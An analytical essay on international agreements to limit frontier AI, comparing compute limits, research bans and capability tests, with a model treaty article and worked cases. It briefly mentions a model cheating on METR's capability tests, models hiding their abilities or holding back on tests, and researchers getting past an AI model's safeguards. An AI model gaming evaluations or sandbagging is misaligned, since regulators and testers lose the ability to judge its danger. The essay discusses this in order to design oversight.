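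Data selection is just as hard to classify. A hospital that trains a classifier to pick out reliable medical text is working on a specific use, but a developer could apply the same technique to a general model. As Patel and Han argue, better data may account for much of the recent progress in pre-training.

The need for expertise varies by task, however. Deciding which methods to approve takes people who understand the leading models, but competent engineers could compare a run's code with the approved list, and they would be needed anyway to re-run samples of training. Governments could also hire some of the many experts who would lose their old jobs because of the ban. The United States and its partners did something similar in 1994, when they set up a centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

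The added intrusion is harder to avoid. Interviews and checks of employment records would involve people who may have done nothing wrong, and some of the interviewers would come from a rival state. MIRI's draft lets the home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. But researchers may not speak freely in front of an official from their own government, so an interview that raised no concerns would prove little. Without the official present, governments would worry that the other side was using the interviews to recruit spies. Auditors inside a laboratory could also learn the methods they were meant to suppress.

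Even with this access, inspectors could miss a small group. The draft does not require anyone to declare 16 H100s, which could run about 5,000 experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, each far below the level that requires approval. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts, but admit that a few people with common hardware could explore a new approach to AI. Such a group would need more chips to test its ideas in large runs, so chip inspections would still help.

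The ban would work best on people who want to obey the law. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, because most researchers want legal jobs and a good reputation. This would slow open research considerably. It would do less to stop a government from running a secret programme, which the other parties would find much harder to detect than a large data centre. Research restrictions are therefore better at reducing g in general than at proving that a rival has stopped.

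### The cost to open science

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, and hope to keep theirs narrow. Broad restrictions have precedents. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The constitutionality of this rule remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

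AI methods may be harder to contain than bomb designs, because researchers can use them with a computer and no special material. Encryption software is a closer comparison. The United States treated it as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but the export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book. A new training method could be printed the same way, and may take up only a few pages.

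A ban on efficiency research would most harm people with few chips. A university that can't afford a large run can still look for ways to train a small model better, and a small country may need cheaper methods to build a model in its own language. Large developers would keep their existing models and methods. The restrictions on chip design would also prevent electricity savings in uses of AI that the treaty allows.

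Secrecy would also make it harder for the treaty's parties to estimate g, because most estimates rely on published methods and models. Under a ban, declared developers would use only approved methods, so the technical body's tests of their models would show little progress even if a secret laboratory was making a lot. The parties could therefore no longer check the schedule for lowering the limit. A cheat could also use a published list of forbidden methods to learn which ones were worth trying. The approved list is safer in this respect because it names only methods that everyone may use.

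The parties could let a joint laboratory continue some of the forbidden research to estimate how quickly a cheating party might improve its AI. The laboratory would need a small staff and tight security, because governments outside the agreement would want to steal its results.

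## Combining input limits with capability tests

Governments that are unwilling to restrict research can test models instead and use the results to correct the input limit. Proposals that combine input limits with capability tests differ mainly in what a developer may do while nobody knows whether its model is dangerous.

| Design | Legal before any test | If a test is inconclusive | Who judges the models |
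|---|---|---|---|
| Tests above a threshold | Training at any size | Depends on who has the burden of proof | Testing specialists, for every model above the threshold |
| A limit that tests can lower | Training up to the limit | The limit stays where it is | Testing specialists, mainly for the strongest legal models |
| A limit that proof of safety can lift | Training up to the limit | The limit stays where it is | Nobody until a developer asks for more, then the best experts available |

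Inspectors also have to count computation in every design, because developers could otherwise avoid the tests by not declaring their runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists claims a verifier might have to confirm, such as the properties of a training run, its compute, the developer's safety tests, their results and the uses of the finished model. Verifiers would have to confirm only the first two for a plain input limit, but most of the list for a combined agreement.

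### Tests above a threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would include at least the United States and China. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold. Developers could legally train models above the threshold, but the institutes or other public bodies would test those models at intervals during training, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to pause the model's development. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. The rules would ideally cover military models too.

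Scholefield and colleagues review earlier proposals that would start regulating at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip speed MIRI uses, 16 H100s reach 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day, so a threshold that low would cover far more models than the institutes could test.

The treaty's recommendations leave it unclear whether a developer may continue after an inconclusive test. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, so an inconclusive result would stop the developer. The next calls for a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, so the same result would let the developer continue. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes only the more permissive rule. The difference is large. The UK's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, so hardly any model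 could pass if developers had to prove safety by tests alone.

The American government faced a similar problem in June 2026. In *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member argued that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements not even the administration knew. The staff member wrote that the government would refuse every request to release a powerful model until a safety standard existed.

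The conditional treaty needs the most testing expertise for routine work, since specialists have to examine every model above the threshold. Rival states also have to trust each other's specialists. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to recognise each other's results. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on American models, which comes close to letting the inspected party decide. (In early 2025 China had no official institute, although five organisations did similar work between them.)

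*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) adds an international agency to monitor national regulators, whose compute-based rules could include risk assessments, approval before training and a further check before release. The agency could notice a lenient regulator, but it would need its own testers to show that a particular verdict was wrong. Those testers would have no agreed standard to apply, because there is not yet a globally recognised benchmark for auditing models, according to *Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 article on AI and aviation rules.

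This design lets developers know in advance whether the tests apply to them. In a fictional scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, a start-up plans a training run at about four times the legal threshold and can tell beforehand that the law will cover it.

The forum post *Beyond the Threshold* proposes setting the threshold two orders of magnitude away from the most capable publicly known model, so that legislators need not keep updating it. If that model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, testing would presumably start at 2 × 10²⁴. This would keep the number of tests manageable, but the threshold would rise as leading developers trained larger models, so a model of a size that once required testing could no longer need it.

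On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for American legislation that also relies on tests. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, even if the tests found no problems. But a 90-day wait would still allow up to four generations of models a year, and it would end even if doubts about the model remained.

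### A limit that tests can lower

In August 2026, Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed using tests to decide when a slowdown begins. Policymakers would first specify how far the automation of AI research can go before it is likely to pose severe risks. If a company's systems exceeded that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research, as described earlier for caps on research compute.

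Until then, no input limit applies, so companies continue their research if a result is inconclusive. Fist and colleagues accept this light start because they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They want any intervention to have few downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.

The companies hold most of the information needed to tell whether AI has reached the threshold. Fist and colleagues ask them to publish what they know about AI's ability to do specific research tasks and about their own progress towards automation. The proposal would keep this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using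 their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Voluntary disclosure may work while no company is close to the threshold, but a company that expected its next report to trigger a slowdown would have a strong reason to stop publishing. Any measurement that can trigger a limit should therefore be compulsory, and outside specialists should be able to repeat it.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, rejects preparing now and stopping later. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and that the danger probably won't become much clearer before it is too late. If that is right, a halt triggered by capability tests could come after the model it was meant to prevent has been built.

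A standing limit avoids some of this risk because it restrains developers before any test has found a danger. Test results can then lead to a lower limit. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if it began today, but say new AI capabilities or methods could weaken it. Specialists who tested the strongest legal models each month might notice this. If their results were unclear, the limit would stay in force and the inspectors could keep counting chips.

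### A limit that proof of safety can lift

Some proposals forbid large models until someone shows that they are safe. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another, by Cass-Beggs and others, would ban development above an "unacceptable" level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available".

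An inconclusive test causes no immediate danger under this design, because the limit stays in place. But people lose the benefits of any harmless models the limit forbids, possibly for many years. *Article IV*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests a milder default for small runs, with a presumption that the treaty's agency will approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Verifiers need little knowledge of AI models until someone asks to lift the limit. They then face a harder judgement than in the other designs, because finding no dangerous ability in a model doesn't prove that it is safe. Developers could present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below an agreed level. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than one accident that damages a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI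 model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may give only a very broad range.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says it is still unclear which conditions should decide when the parties relax a limit. One simple option is to set a date. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a pause of perhaps ten years in training new leading models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Manufacturers could also set these chips to run only approved models. With a fixed date, the parties would not have to argue about safety for ten years, but the date gives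 no evidence that training will be safe when the pause ends.

### Two tests instead of one

Capability tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and the difficulty of a test affects which error is more likely. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests so realistic that a pass would convince policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial with real novices. However, failing such a demanding test is weaker evidence of safety than failing an easier one.

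An agreement can use an easy test to clear models and a hard one to forbid them. To prevent unaided AI research, it could forbid models that complete at least half of the month-long projects from the earlier capability clause. The easy test could use projects that take a researcher one week. A model that completes fewer than half of those is probably a long way from replacing researchers, provided it is not holding back.

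Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety for errors in such estimates. Here the margin is the gap between 40 and 170 hours of work. Fist and colleagues say that AI's software abilities double every seven months. If the length of research projects that AI can complete grew at that rate, leading models would cross the gap in about 15 months.

### A model article

Two articles in *Just Security* make a general case for an agreement of this kind. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on leading AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) adds that constraints can apply to both the development and the deployment of AI, in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Even if both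 countries accept this, the agreement still has to specify what happens when an audit finds a danger or is inconclusive.

The article below sets a standing limit that test results can lower and that the parties can raise if they agree that larger models are safe. The numbers are illustrative.

1. *Scope.* This article applies to every AI model that anyone trains on a Party's territory or under its control, for civilian or military use.
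2. *Counted input.* A model's count includes all compute that anyone used to train it or to write its private training data, and the training of any direct teacher model from the same country. If records are missing, inspectors shall count the chip-hours as training at the chips' top speed.
3. *Limit.* No Party shall permit a model with a count above 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. *Tests.* A joint body shall test every model with a count above 10²⁴ FLOP, halfway through training and at the end. A developer may continue with a model that fails the easy test. If a model passes the hard test, the Party shall stop all work on it and all use of it. A Party that learns of a smaller model that might pass the hard test shall submit it within seven days.
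5. *Revision.* The numbers in clauses 3 and 4 fall by 9% each month. If the compute needed for a given test result falls faster than this, the joint body shall lower both numbers to match within 30 days. If a model passes the hard test, the limit falls to a tenth of that model's count, unless it is already lower. Only the Parties together may raise either number.
6. *Missing evidence.* If a required result is missing, falls between the two tests or is in dispute, the developer shall not train the model further, release it or use it for AI research. Each Party may dispute three results a year and shall give its reasons in writing.

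Inspectors can enforce clause 3 mainly by counting chips and checking job records. Enforcing clauses 4 and 5 requires people who can test leading models. Clause 6 sets out what the parties should do when those people can't reach a conclusion.

### Four cases

**A large ordinary run.** A company wants to train a translation model for thirty languages with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Clause 3 forbids the run as soon as the company declares it, without any testing. This is a drawback, because the model would probably have been harmless. The company could instead train a smaller version with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it finished within about seven months, before the limit fell below that amount. Clause 4 would then apply, and the company could release the model once the model had failed the week-long research projects.

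Suppose a university group trains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and a new way of teaching it to reason. The run is too small to require a test. The group then lets the model think for much longer than usual and unexpectedly finds that it completes 60% of the month-long projects, a dangerous result. The last sentence of clause 4 requires the government to submit the model, and clause 5 then cuts the limit to 5 × 10²² FLOP.

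The article handles this case badly. It works only if the group notices what the model can do and tells its government. The new limit is also 1/2,000 of the old one. It would forbid training runs that cost about $50,000, yet 16 undeclared H100s could exceed it in 37 days. Even if the model were deleted, several other groups might copy the method before the parties could restrict chips and research further.

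**An efficiency breakthrough.** In the first month of the agreement, a developer matches the best permitted model with a tenth of its compute. No model has passed the hard test. The joint body confirms the result and, under clause 5, the limit falls from 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company has already used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run, which is now over the limit, so it loses work that cost about $30 million at MIRI's prices.

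The developer can't easily hide a breakthrough by using the full 10²⁶ FLOP, because the testers would see an unusually strong model. A government could still reserve the method for a secret site and never declare a model trained with it. The testers also have to make sure that the developer didn't just train its model on projects similar to those in the test, or they would lower everyone's limit unnecessarily.

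Suppose an American model is within the size limit but cheats in its capability tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's. If the testers count cheating as failure, the model fails the easy test and its developer may release it. If they discard those attempts, it passes the easy test but fails the hard one. If they count cheating as success, it passes the hard test and is illegal. American testers want to count cheating as failure, while Chinese testers want to count it as success.

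Under clause 6, the developer can't release the model or use it for research until the joint body clears it. But China could dispute the three most valuable American models each year and refuse to be satisfied, and the United States could do the same to China. A panel from other countries with a deadline would prevent endless disputes, but neither power is likely to accept one.

A dispute in 2026 shows why the clause demands written reasons. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes how Amazon researchers reportedly got past the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within about a day, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use them. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and the public regained access to Fable 5 only after 18 days. Anthropic said the order gave no specific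 details of the security concern, and Rasser says it remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked the researchers' claims. A rival government could do more damage with a similar power than the US government did.

### Do the weaknesses add up?

Critics could object that a combination has the problems of both methods. The limit still misses dangerous small models and blocks harmless large ones, and the tests still miss models that hide their abilities. The parties would also need two kinds of inspectors, reveal more secrets and have more to dispute.

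Supporters can rely on the input limit when a test fails only if the limit forbids something by itself. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones exceed a compute threshold. Suppose also that tests identify 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that the threshold's errors are unrelated to the tests' errors.

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped |
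|---|---|---|
| Ban above the line, no tests | 80% | 10% |
| Tests for every model, no ban | 70% | 10% |
| Tests only above the line | 56% | 1% |
| Ban above the line, tests below it | 94% | 19% |

When a compute threshold only decides which models get tested, as in the conditional treaty, a dangerous model gets through if either the threshold or the test misses it. The objection is right about this design, which stops fewer dangerous models than either method alone. The design suits domestic regulators because it also blocks very few harmless models. If an agreement instead bans models above the threshold and requires tests below it, a dangerous model gets through only if both methods miss it.

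The 94% figure is optimistic because the model article doesn't require tests below 10²⁴ FLOP and the errors of the two methods are partly related. A secret site avoids both the compute count and the tests, and a small model that needs a lot of inference may be both under the limit and hard to test properly.

The reply also fails if governments relax the limit because they trust the tests. A party that would have insisted on 10²⁵ FLOP might accept 10²⁶ once a testing body exists, and safety between those two limits would then depend entirely on the tests. Drafters should set the limit in clause 3 at the level they would choose if there were no tests.

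If the joint body stopped working, chip inspectors could still enforce clause 3 and the monthly cuts. But clause 6 would freeze all new models above the testing threshold, because nobody could clear them. This would in effect lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and either country could cause it by withdrawing its testers.
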